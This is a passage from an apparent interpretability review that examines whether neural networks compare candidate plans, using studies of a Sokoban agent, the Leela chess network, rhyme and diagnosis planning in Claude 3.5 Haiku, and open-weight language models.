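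These negative values also let the network backtrack. Because the extension kernels work in both directions, they carry a negative value from the blocked end of a route back towards its start, weakening each square. Taufeeque and colleagues trace this in a large level where a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction. The route can continue straight or turn, and it continues straight because the weights for that direction are larger. It then runs into a wall, turns, and hits a second wall. Negative values spread back to the junction and weaken the straight option, so the turn becomes active and leads to the box.

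To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values at the second wall positive. Instead of backtracking, the network then tried to connect its route through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned square had lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square went negative. Flipping the neighbour's sign prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant-future moves and in 48.9% for channels that hold near-future moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the near-future channels, including competition between routes.

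### Two equally good routes

When a box can go more than one way, the network selects one direction through a winner-take-all step. At each square, the kernels that connect the near-future channels strengthen each direction's activation and subtract the other directions' activations from it.

A small calculation shows how this can turn a slight lead into a complete victory. Let $d$ be the activation of "down" and $r$ that of "right", and suppose that each pass through the network changes them to

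$$d' = 1.2\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r' = 1.2\,r - 0.5\,d.$$

The weights are invented, but their signs match those Taufeeque and colleagues found. If "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.96, four passes bring them to 0.40 and 0.07, and "right" falls below zero on the fifth. Without the subtraction, five passes would give 2.49 and 2.39, and both directions would stay active.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared almost at once, with similar activations at the box's square, and both grew longer over the next few passes. The route that began with "down" had a slight advantage because the "down" channel strengthens itself more than the "right" channel does. Over the next two steps, this advantage grew and the other route became inactive.

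Then they set the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero and ran the level again. This time, both routes stayed active.

This is a variant of the inhibition test. The researchers left both candidates in place and cut the connection between them, which amounts to setting $w$ to zero in the accumulator equations. The cut had an effect, so the routes were not independent. The second route grew alongside the first from the start, so it wasn't a fallback. The softmax at the output can't explain the result, because the suppression happens in channels before it.

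The experiment used a single level built for the purpose. That would be thin evidence in most networks, but this one applies the same kernels at every square of every level, so the inhibition can't be peculiar to that level. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four networks trained from other random seeds. In all four, each direction's channels strengthen themselves and inhibit those of the other directions. This comparison covers only the weights, so it shows that training reliably produces connections that let directions compete. The causal evidence comes from the original network.

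The directions at a single square compete with each other, and a whole route loses because its direction loses at a square the route needs.

### Plans that don't have to compete

Some path channels are exempt from this inhibition. Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times, the first going right and the second going down. The agent has to make both moves, so they aren't alternatives. The network keeps the later one in a long-term channel, where the winner-take-all step doesn't suppress it.

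Recordings averaged over many such squares show that the near-future "right" channel keeps activity in the near-future "down" channel low until the agent has pushed the first box to the right, even though the long-term channel already sends it input. After that push, the inhibition disappears and the "down" channel becomes active.

A probe that only detected both directions at the square would make these two moves look like competing options. In this network, both channels can be active either because the choice is unresolved or because the moves form a sequence, and the connections between the channels distinguish the two cases.

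### Does the activation measure value?

The kernel experiment shows that the stronger activation wins, but not that it belongs to the better route. *Interpreting learned search* goes further and describes the path activations as analogous to a value function, the part of a search algorithm that estimates how good each option is. It draws this analogy because the activations determine which route survives and when the network backtracks, and because the kernels carry evidence for and against a route along its length.

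Taufeeque and colleagues state that the path activations do not capture a route's length, although length is the obvious thing for such a value to include. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target and gained 10 for finishing the level, so a shorter route is worth more. Shorter routes usually win anyway, because the kernels extend every route at the same pace. A shorter route therefore connects the box to its target sooner, then gains strength and suppresses its rival before the rival is complete.

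In an appendix, the researchers test this explanation by making the network choose the worse route. They built a level in which a box could reach its target by a 13-square route on the left or a 7-square route on the right. They started the network with both routes already in its internal state, except for the last two squares of each. Both routes reached the target, but the left one arrived with a higher activation because of the straight-line kernels, and it suppressed the shorter route. When they left out three squares on the left and two on the right, the right-hand route won.

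If the activations measured value, the 7-square route should have won in both runs, because the other route always needed six more pushes, with a penalty of 0.1 points per push.

This experiment is closer to a flip test than a score test. The researchers changed the state of one candidate by a single square, and the network's choice switched. The switch also appeared in the plan itself, where one route suppressed the other. But the consequences of both routes stayed the same, and the researchers changed how much of the route the network had already represented. That amount is a score only in the sense that it decides which route wins. The experiment used two settings in one level, so it also can't show whether a larger lead takes a larger change to overturn.

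The backtracking experiments are better evidence for something like value. At the junction, going straight on is the same move before and after the route hits the second wall, but its activation falls because of what lies further along. A score test is designed to detect this pattern, and the sign-flipping intervention shows that the signal from the wall causes it. Here the activation tracks whether the route can be completed. That is one part of a route's value, and the most important part in Sokoban, where failing a level is much worse than taking a few extra steps.

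Even so, which plan wins sometimes depends on factors with no apparent connection to value. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changes which plan wins in ways that don't correspond to the best plan, and they can't yet explain why.

The network does estimate value in a second output, called the critic, which predicts the total reward still to come. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used probes to predict the critic's output from the network's activations. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers saw no sign that the single-square probes read off the values of separate plans. They suspect that the whole-board probe counts the squares the agent is going to step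 on. If the critic does the same, its estimate reflects the length of the plan the network already has, which would not help the network choose between two routes.

The researchers don't consistently describe the network as having a value function. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the winner-take-all step under the heading "Value function" but conclude only that they can identify "sort of a value function". The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* doesn't mention a value function.

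The wording matters because the slides also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. *Interpreting learned search* argues that the network's learned value differs from the training reward only in benign ways, such as ignoring length. This reasonably describes the network's behavior on ordinary levels, where the first route to connect is usually the shorter one. But the appendix shows that the network prefers short routes because they usually connect first. It lost this preference when the longer route got a head start, whereas a network that chose by estimated total reward would have kept it.

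A cleaner score test would be easy to run on this network. A researcher could take the level with two equally good routes, add a wall near the far end of one, and record the activation of that route's first push. To separate the route's value from its feasibility, the researcher could add a short detour there instead of the wall, and draw both routes in advance so that they still connect at the same moment. If the activation fell for the wall but not for the detour, it would reflect whether the route works rather than how long it is.

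## Two lines of play in the chess network Leela

The Sokoban network can revise its plan over many passes, but the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has only one. The full engine uses a separate search program to try out many continuations before it moves, but its policy network also plays well alone. It reads the board once and gives a probability for every legal move, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. If the network compares lines of play, it has to do so within that single pass.

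The network is a 15-layer transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each token. Attention lets each square draw information from every other. After the last layer, the network computes each move's logit using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. A softmax then turns the logits of the legal moves into probabilities.

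### Looking ahead along a single line

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so checkmate is the third.

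For every puzzle, they made an altered board, for instance by adding or removing one piece, that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small one on the weaker network's output. They then patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

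One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights on each board. Zeroing the weight that links these two squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the others together. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

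So a move that Leela hasn't yet played, and that depends on the opponent's reply, affects which move it plays now. But each of these puzzles has a single winning line. Jenner and colleagues state that they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, the comparison they would call search.

### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for positions in which two lines are in contention and found 609 among the roughly four million puzzles on Lichess. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and ideally close to 50%. Within each line, it also had to give at least 70% to the opponent's reply and to the third move. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution. Cruz left out solutions that end in checkmate, because Leela seems to process those differently. The first and third moves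 of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that the effects of patching them could be told apart.

On each altered board, both lines' first moves were still legal, but Leela gave both a much lower probability. This was necessary because a board that weakened only one line could have biased the result. Cruz then patched one square at a time and recorded the log-odds of each line's first move.

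With two lines of play, A and B, patching the square where B's first move lands consistently raised the log-odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square where B's *third* move lands often raised them too. The effects varied between types of puzzle and seemed largest in those where L12H12 normally matters most.

Patching the first-move square directly damages B's first move, whether or not the network has looked ahead, because Leela computes that move's logit from the square. The effect of the third-move square is more informative because neither first move lands there. Information stored there must normally pass through attention to the squares of a first move before it can affect the choice. A later consequence of line B therefore influences whether Leela starts on line A.

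This comes close to a score test, because the patch leaves B's first move the same, changes only what the network represents about a later point in the line, and makes the network favor B less. But Cruz didn't isolate a quantity that represents how good line B is. The patched activations contain everything the network has computed about that square, which may include facts that matter to line A.

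The experiment also didn't measure inhibition between the lines. Cruz reports log-odds rather than the two separate logits, so the softmax could produce part of the effect. Cruz also didn't measure whether weakening line B strengthens activations on line A's squares.

The samples are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four types that Cruz plots. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the first moves weren't evenly matched after all. This probably makes the effects look smaller than they would in a real tie, so it's not a reason to doubt their direction.

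### Separate routes to the output

Cruz also zeroed attention weights in L12H12 on the puzzles with two lines. The head carried information from each line's third-move square to that line's first-move square, with no significant flow between lines A and B. This is what would happen if each line's future moves supported only its own first move, and the two first moves interacted only in the softmax.

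One head's behavior can't answer the question for the whole network, and L12H12 behaved differently on a few boards that Cruz composed by hand. These boards offered two ways to force checkmate, and the head also linked the third-move square of one line to the first-move square of the other. Lichess had no puzzles of this kind, and Leela sometimes played neither winning move, so the boards may be too unusual to show how the head normally works.

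Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, measured interactions between moves more broadly, in a newer and stronger Leela network called BT4. They replaced the attention layers and MLPs with sparse features and, for each of the network's top two moves, selected the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. Only about 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both. They then ablated features and measured the change in later ones. In positions where the top move's probability was at least 80 percentage points higher than the second's, the average change was 67.1% in features for the same move and 1.8% in features for the other move.

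These figures are the closest we have to an inhibition test on Leela, and they suggest that the two moves hardly interact. Evidence from positions where the moves are close would be more convincing, since a move that leads by 80 points has little competition left to suppress. The formula also averages signed changes, so the effects could cancel if an ablation strengthened some of the rival's features and weakened others.

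Lin and colleagues report the logits for one of their examples, which show how each move's score changed before the softmax normalized them. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture. When they ablated a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the checkmate's logit rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the other queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24. The checkmate's probability rose to 90.6%. If only its own logit had changed, it would have reached about 64%.

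So the rival moves' scores fell even before the softmax. But the ablated feature represents a pawn that none of the three moves involves. The feature influences all three moves, so the experiment doesn't show that any move suppresses another.

A chess network could still be searching even if each line of play influences the output independently, because the first step of the plan is the network's output, unlike in the rhyming example. If each first move's logit reflected how well its line turns out, the softmax would compare those values and favour the best line without any inhibition between lines.

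### A computed solution that loses

That condition fails in thousands of puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read out its top-ranked move after each layer. They set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the part of the network that computes the logits. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first after some middle layer but not at the end. Using the filters of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

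In one "forgotten" puzzle, where an earlier layer favors the correct move but the final output doesn't, a queen sacrifice forces checkmate. Just before the last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 54%, and another capture by the queen, which loses the game, has 23%. After the last layer, the sacrifice has 29% and the losing capture has 64%.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier experiments on forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and the middle layers find the right move by luck. In 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct move more than nearly all patches to random squares did. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes recovered the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on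 solved puzzles.

They also tested whether the correct move's temporary lead depends on look-ahead. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. The correct move lost the top spot in 29.9% of these puzzles when they zeroed the L12H12 weight, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. When they also zeroed the corresponding weight in a second head, the 29.9% rose to 44.4%. Look-ahead clearly still runs in forgotten puzzles and helps the right move. For more than half of these puzzles, though, the experiment doesn't show that the lead depended on look-ahead. The information may take other routes, or simpler cues may be enough.

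A learned preference for safe play seems to override the correct move. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. Much of the change happens in the last MLP. Right before it, after the final attention step, the network still solves 63.4% of the puzzles.

To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues used an older version of the chess program Stockfish to score how much each move reduces the opponent's threats. They used 10,000 ordinary positions to calculate a direction in Leela's activations that strengthens its preference for such moves, then steered against that direction after the second-to-last layer. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved,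 and steering along random directions helped far less.

The steering changed Leela's choice, but it wasn't a flip test, because it added the same vector to all 64 squares in every puzzle. This changed how much Leela favours a whole class of moves rather than the score of one candidate. The result is good evidence that something like caution outweighs look-ahead, but Sandmann and colleagues don't describe how the network implements this caution, and the Stockfish measure is only a stand-in for it.

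### Why an evaluation need not decide

A move's logit combines everything the network has computed for and against the move. Suppose look-ahead adds 2 to the logit of a sacrifice and a learned bias against sacrifices subtracts 3. A quiet move with a logit of 0 then leads by 1. Without look-ahead, it would lead by 3. Look-ahead therefore has a causal effect on the logits but doesn't change which move ranks first. Leela's layers also rescale their running total, so the actual contributions don't simply add, but the same thing can happen.

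Training can produce such a network because most sacrifices lose and positions like these puzzles are rare, so a bias against sacrifices is usually right. To check whether the training objective was at fault, Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the objective would have rewarded the solution if these positions had occurred in training.

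Leela has a second output, the value head, which predicts who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela plays. These predictions come from separate passes, in which the move is already on the board, so they don't show that the network valued both moves correctly before choosing the wrong one. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% on solved puzzles. The pass that chooses the move contains a look-ahead signal in favour of the solution, but nobody has found accurate valuations of the two moves in it.

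In a flip test on a forgotten puzzle, how much the look-ahead signal must increase to change Leela's move would therefore depend on how strongly the network favors safe moves, even when the safe move's line is losing.

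## Rhyme words and diagnoses in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A rhyme comes after the words that prepare for it, unlike Leela's first move, so Claude 3.5 Haiku would have to compare "rabbit" with "habit" well before the final softmax.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and that they expected one path for making sense and another for rhyming, which would meet only at the last word. Their evidence for planning is more convincing because they didn't expect to find it. But they designed their experiments to test whether the model plans, not whether it compares plans.

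### From the rhyme to the line

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If the model always takes its most likely next token, it continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced an attribution graph back from the word "rabbit" and found that much of the path ran through the line-break token between the two lines:

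- Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et".
- These rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break.
- The candidates' features then activate "say rabbit" features just before the last word, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

A second graph, traced back from the word "like", shows how the plan affects the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activate features that usually precede comparisons such as "like a", and these favour the word "like".

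Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their transcoder may lack features for some of the words the model plans.

### Editing the plan

The researchers then edited the features on the line break in the original model. To suppress a word, they usually set its features to −10 times their normal activation. In one set of experiments, they kept "His hunger was like a starving" and let the model finish the line. In another, they let it rewrite the whole line and sampled 500 versions for each edit.

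| Edit at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when the model rewrites the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | "rabbit" 81%, "habit" 19% | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "habit" 95%, "rabbit" 2% | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress both words | "crab, it" 7%, "rat" 6%, "bandit" 3% | "it" 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both words and add "green" | "green" 41%, in three phrasings | "green" 73% |
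| Suppress the rhyme sound | "jaguar" 35%, "cobra" 21% | "blabber" 5%, "grabber" 4% |
| Replace the rhyme sound with "ee" | "chimpanzee" 42%, "flea" 10% | "glee" 14%, "see" 5% |

Another test fixed only the opening "His hunger was", which left more of the line free. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the continuation from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", and the activity of the features that prepare a simile fell to zero.

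To find out where the plan matters, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added the one for "green" at one token at a time. The edit made the model write "green" only when they applied it at the line break, which is also the only place where the planned-word features are active.

Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

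Together these results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, forward and backward.

### Does "habit" rise when "rabbit" falls?

The inhibition test depends on how active the "habit" features are while "rabbit" is suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues report this in their figures but don't discuss it in their text. "Habit" stayed at 98% of its normal activation, both when the model only finished the line and when it rewrote it. In the experiment that began after "His hunger was", no group of features rose above 106%. If the candidates inhibited each other, suppressing one should clearly raise the activation of another, as in the earlier example, where it doubled with an inhibition of 0.5.

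So the jump of "habit" from 19% to 95% needs another explanation, and the softmax is enough. The odds of "habit" against "rabbit" grew by a factor of

$$\frac{95/2}{19/81} \approx 200.$$

Suppose the edit lowered the logit of "rabbit" by $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ and changed no other logit. Out of the original 100 parts of probability, "rabbit" would drop from 81 parts to 0.4, while "habit" would keep its 19. If all other words together had about 0.6 parts, which rounding would hide, "habit" would now have 19 parts out of 20, or 95%, without any extra support.

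When the model rewrote the whole line, the share of samples ending in "rabbit" fell from 22% to 2%, but the share ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%. "Habit" would have risen to about 43% if the other endings had gained in proportion to their original shares. With 500 samples for each edit, the drop in "habit" is unlikely to be chance. The published results don't explain it. The two words look and sound alike, so strongly suppressing "rabbit" may also weaken later features that both words use.

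This affects how to interpret the study's best-known result. The edit shifts the line's ending towards "habit" if the opening words are already in place. If the model chooses those words itself, the most common ending after the edit is "it", and "habit" was more common than "rabbit" even before the edit.

The flat 98% is evidence against strong inhibition at the line break, but the method could have hidden some. Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues describe. It calculates the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers once, then holds them fixed throughout that range. A change to "rabbit" can still act directly on a "habit" feature in a later layer of the range. But if "rabbit" normally inhibits "habit" by activating a third feature, the fixed outputs can block that indirect effect.

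Ameisen and colleagues warn that direct effects measured this way are nearly certain to agree with the attribution graph, and that the indirect effects are the informative ones. If the "habit" features lie within the edited layers, the 98% adds little to what the graph already implied. If they lie in the same layer as the "rabbit" features or an earlier one, the edit couldn't have affected them. A better test would let the effects of the edit spread and measure "habit" several layers later.

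The experiment that suppressed both words helps test the fallback account. If later layers simply generate another rhyme once "rabbit" fails, they should still produce "habit" after its features on the line break are suppressed. Instead, the model spread its probability thinly over endings such as "crab, it" and "rat". So the "habit" features probably help produce the word, rather than later layers generating it from scratch. Setting those features to zero would have given stronger evidence, because setting them to −10 times their normal value makes "habit" less likely whatever would otherwise have produced it.

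### Different scores or different inputs

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" seem to be the ordinary features for those words, which also respond when the model reads them. They identify the candidates, but Lindsey and colleagues report no separate feature for how well each would work as an ending, so any score would have to be in the strength of the activation.

Suppressing the rhyme sound comes closest to testing whether the model scores candidates. It removed the reason for choosing the two candidate words without editing the words themselves, and their activations fell to 9% and 7% of normal. This would be expected if the model scored the candidates, but also if it had simply learned to activate words ending in "it" whenever it represents that sound, without evaluating any line that might end in them. Because the edit weakened both candidates by about the same amount, it also can't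 show what makes one stronger than the other.

"Green" doesn't rhyme with anything in the first line, yet 73% of the rewritten lines ended with it. If a later computation checked how well each candidate rhymed, it should have rejected "green" or at least made it less likely. But the researchers added "green" at five times its maximum activation, which may have overwhelmed a check that works at normal strengths.

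The simplest reading is that the candidates receive different amounts of input. The rhyme features activate both, and "rabbit" may get extra input from the mention of a carrot. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggests how the input could vary. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt" and "-en" alongside features for the whole sound. The researchers don't know whether the models work this way or the transcoders split one feature into several.

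If the split is real, a word that matches more of the sound receives more input, so its activation would be a crude score for rhyme. Asking for an ending that a doctor would warn against, as suggested earlier, could show whether the activation reflects anything beyond sound.

A flip test also requires changing one candidate while its rival stays active. In the "grab it" poem, the researchers never raised "habit" on its own, and they added "green" only after suppressing both original words. Suppressing "rabbit" removed the support for "like", but this would happen under every account, because the "rabbit" features provide that support.

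The 25 other poems may be closer to a flip test, since Lindsey and colleagues don't mention suppressing the original endings there. In one poem, adding "green" changed the whole line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But a very strong "green" could outweigh the original plan at every word without the model ever comparing the two. To tell whether the model compared them, the researchers would have to measure the original plan's influence on the early words.

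The size of the edits is a problem for all of these results. A planned word's activation normally ranges from zero to its usual value, so −10 times that value is far outside the range. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large edits because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That's reasonable, but it means the experiments don't show how small a change would switch the model from one ending to the other.

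### Competition that an attribution graph can miss

An attribution graph can show one active feature directly inhibiting another, as an edge with a negative weight. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer test model names Michael Jordan's sport, its basketball features have negative edges to the "football" logit. For the rhyming poem, Lindsey and colleagues describe only positive edges from the candidates to later features.

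By contrasting prompts, Lindsey and colleagues also found that recognising a famous name suppresses the model's default refusal to answer. A graph would normally omit a suppressed response like this.

Competition through attention is harder to find. The later words of the line get the plan from the line break by attending to it. Through one attention head, a feature's effect on a later feature is

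$$\alpha \, a \, w,$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $w$ is a fixed weight, and $\alpha$ is the attention that the head pays to the line break. Suppose, for illustration, that the head carrying "habit" gives the line break an attention weight of 0.1 while "rabbit" is active and 0.4 once "rabbit" is gone. The influence of "habit" then quadruples although its activation hasn't changed. A graph with frozen attention keeps $\alpha$ at 0.1 and predicts no change.

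A single attention head can't select "rabbit" over "habit" just by attending to a different token, because the features for both words are active on the same token, the line break. But heads differ in which features they pass on, so the choice could depend on which heads attend to the line break.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does make some choices this way. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to the banana when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

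The rhyming experiments may share the graph's limitation. Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed both in their graphs and during their interventions. If Lindsey and colleagues did the same when they applied the technique, attention from the words already in the prompt couldn't shift from one plan to the other after an edit.

Freezing attention can also make an edit look more powerful than it is. In an experiment on repeated names, Kamath and colleagues had to edit many heads because other heads seemed to compensate. They needed to edit fewer than half as many for the same effect when they froze the other heads' attention.

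Lindsey and colleagues give an example of a link missing from one of their own graphs. When the model completes a French prompt for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't capture.

Kamath and colleagues' method fills in part of the gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one token to another is

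$$s = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the activations at the two tokens and the matrices belong to the head. Writing each activation as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, so the researchers can see which pairs attract attention. This explains the score of each position. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and the researchers still have to search for important inhibitory effects by hand.

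The researchers applied the method to the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. The heads that fetch the answer attend more to tokens with "correct answer" features, which are active on the option 1945. When the researchers weakened these features on that option and added them to another option, the model's answer changed.

The "correct answer" features are closer to a score than anything in the rhyming study. They are separate from the content of the options and can be moved from one option to another. The options also occupy different tokens, so they compete for attention within a head. The features may still only label options as right or wrong, because the experiment doesn't show whether the model can use them to choose between a good option and a slightly better one.

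### Two diagnoses at once

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model answered a medical question. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name one other symptom to check for. Its most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

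The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it are active. Features for biliary disorders, such as an inflamed gallbladder, are active at the same time. The preeclampsia features receive by far their strongest input from pregnancy features, followed by blood pressure features.

The researchers set the preeclampsia features to −2 times their normal activation. Of the five groups of features for related symptoms, four fell to zero and the other to 37% of its normal activation. The model's question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of biliary disease, and its explanation gave a suspected gallbladder problem as the reason. The biliary features stayed at 98% of their normal activation.

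The medical result has the same logical form as the rhyming result. Two candidates are active, the researchers suppress the leading one, and the output then suits the other. In both cases, the second candidate's activation hardly changes. Preeclampsia corresponds to "rabbit", biliary disease to "habit", and the symptom to ask about to the words that lead up to the rhyme. The medical edit is much milder, so its result is less likely to come from pushing the network into an unnatural state.

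Like the rhyme experiment, this one doesn't show whether the model compares candidates or only holds several at once. If each diagnosis independently makes its own symptoms more likely to be chosen, suppressing preeclampsia would still leave decreased appetite as a leading option. The researchers didn't strengthen the biliary features while preeclampsia was still active, and they didn't look for a separate score for each diagnosis.

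Both experiments would be fairly easy to run on a medical prompt. Researchers could raise the patient's blood pressure in the prompt in small steps and record how the preeclampsia features respond. High blood pressure isn't direct evidence against gallbladder disease, so if the biliary features fell at the same time, that would suggest that the diagnoses compete to explain the pain. Suppressing the preeclampsia features should then undo that fall.

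Other cases in the study give reason not to assume that diagnoses inhibit each other. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the model represents bleeding around the brain and outputs a question about neck stiffness. The features for this bleeding also activate features for symptoms of meningitis, although meningitis is an unlikely diagnosis here.

The model's choice of question could be evidence that it compares diagnoses, because a good diagnostic question separates the candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vomiting occurs in 60% of patients with either of two diseases, while blurred vision occurs in 40% of patients with one disease and in none with the other. A model that only adds each symptom's rates across the two diseases would ask about vomiting, which totals 1.2 against 0.4 for blurred vision, though the answer wouldn't help separate them. A model that compares the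 diseases should ask about blurred vision, because only its rate differs between them.

A question about visual disturbances would separate the diagnoses in this way, but the preeclampsia features promote it without any input from the biliary ones. Lindsey and colleagues discuss a harder case, a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart, are both active. The model outputs a question about chest pain, which separates the two conditions well. However, both sets of features raise the logit of "chest", so adding their effects would produce the same question as comparing the diagnoses. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had estimated how likely chest pain would be under each diagnosis.

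## Rhyme planning in open-weight language models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the company hasn't released the model's weights. In 2026, several researchers looked for the same kind of planning in open-weight models. Their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to almost no long-range planning in couplets. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which token they edited and what they counted as planning.

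### Steering towards another rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (1B to 32B). For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they ran 85 first lines through the model and averaged its activations at one token near the end of the line. To steer from family 1 to family 2, they added the vector

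$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

at that token, in a single layer, while the model read a new first line. They used whichever layer and token worked best for each model.

Gemma 2 9B normally follows a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they produced the original one without it.

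Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering on the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

Editing a model's representation of the first line's last word gives only weak evidence of planning by itself. In the lowest layers, this has much the same effect as replacing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvises its rhymes would rhyme with the replacement. So Maar and colleagues also checked the words leading up to the second line's rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line prepares for its rhyme, that word should come from the right rhyme family more often than chance. It did in all 23 models, and when the second line had been written under steering, the model filled in words from the new family at close to the normal rate.

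In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads account for much of this effect. In the middle of one couplet, the unsteered model favours "every trick" over "sun and rain" by 2.6 logits. Steering towards "-ain" makes it favour "sun and rain" by 5.5. When the researchers gave only those two heads their steered outputs and left the rest of the model unsteered, it favoured "sun and rain" by 4.6. Across four couplets, the two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. They attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but usually affect the next token only towards the end of the second line.

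### Where the rhyme is used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui distinguished what a probe can decode from what the model uses. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, from 0.6B to 70B parameters. They used probes on the activations at the line break to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

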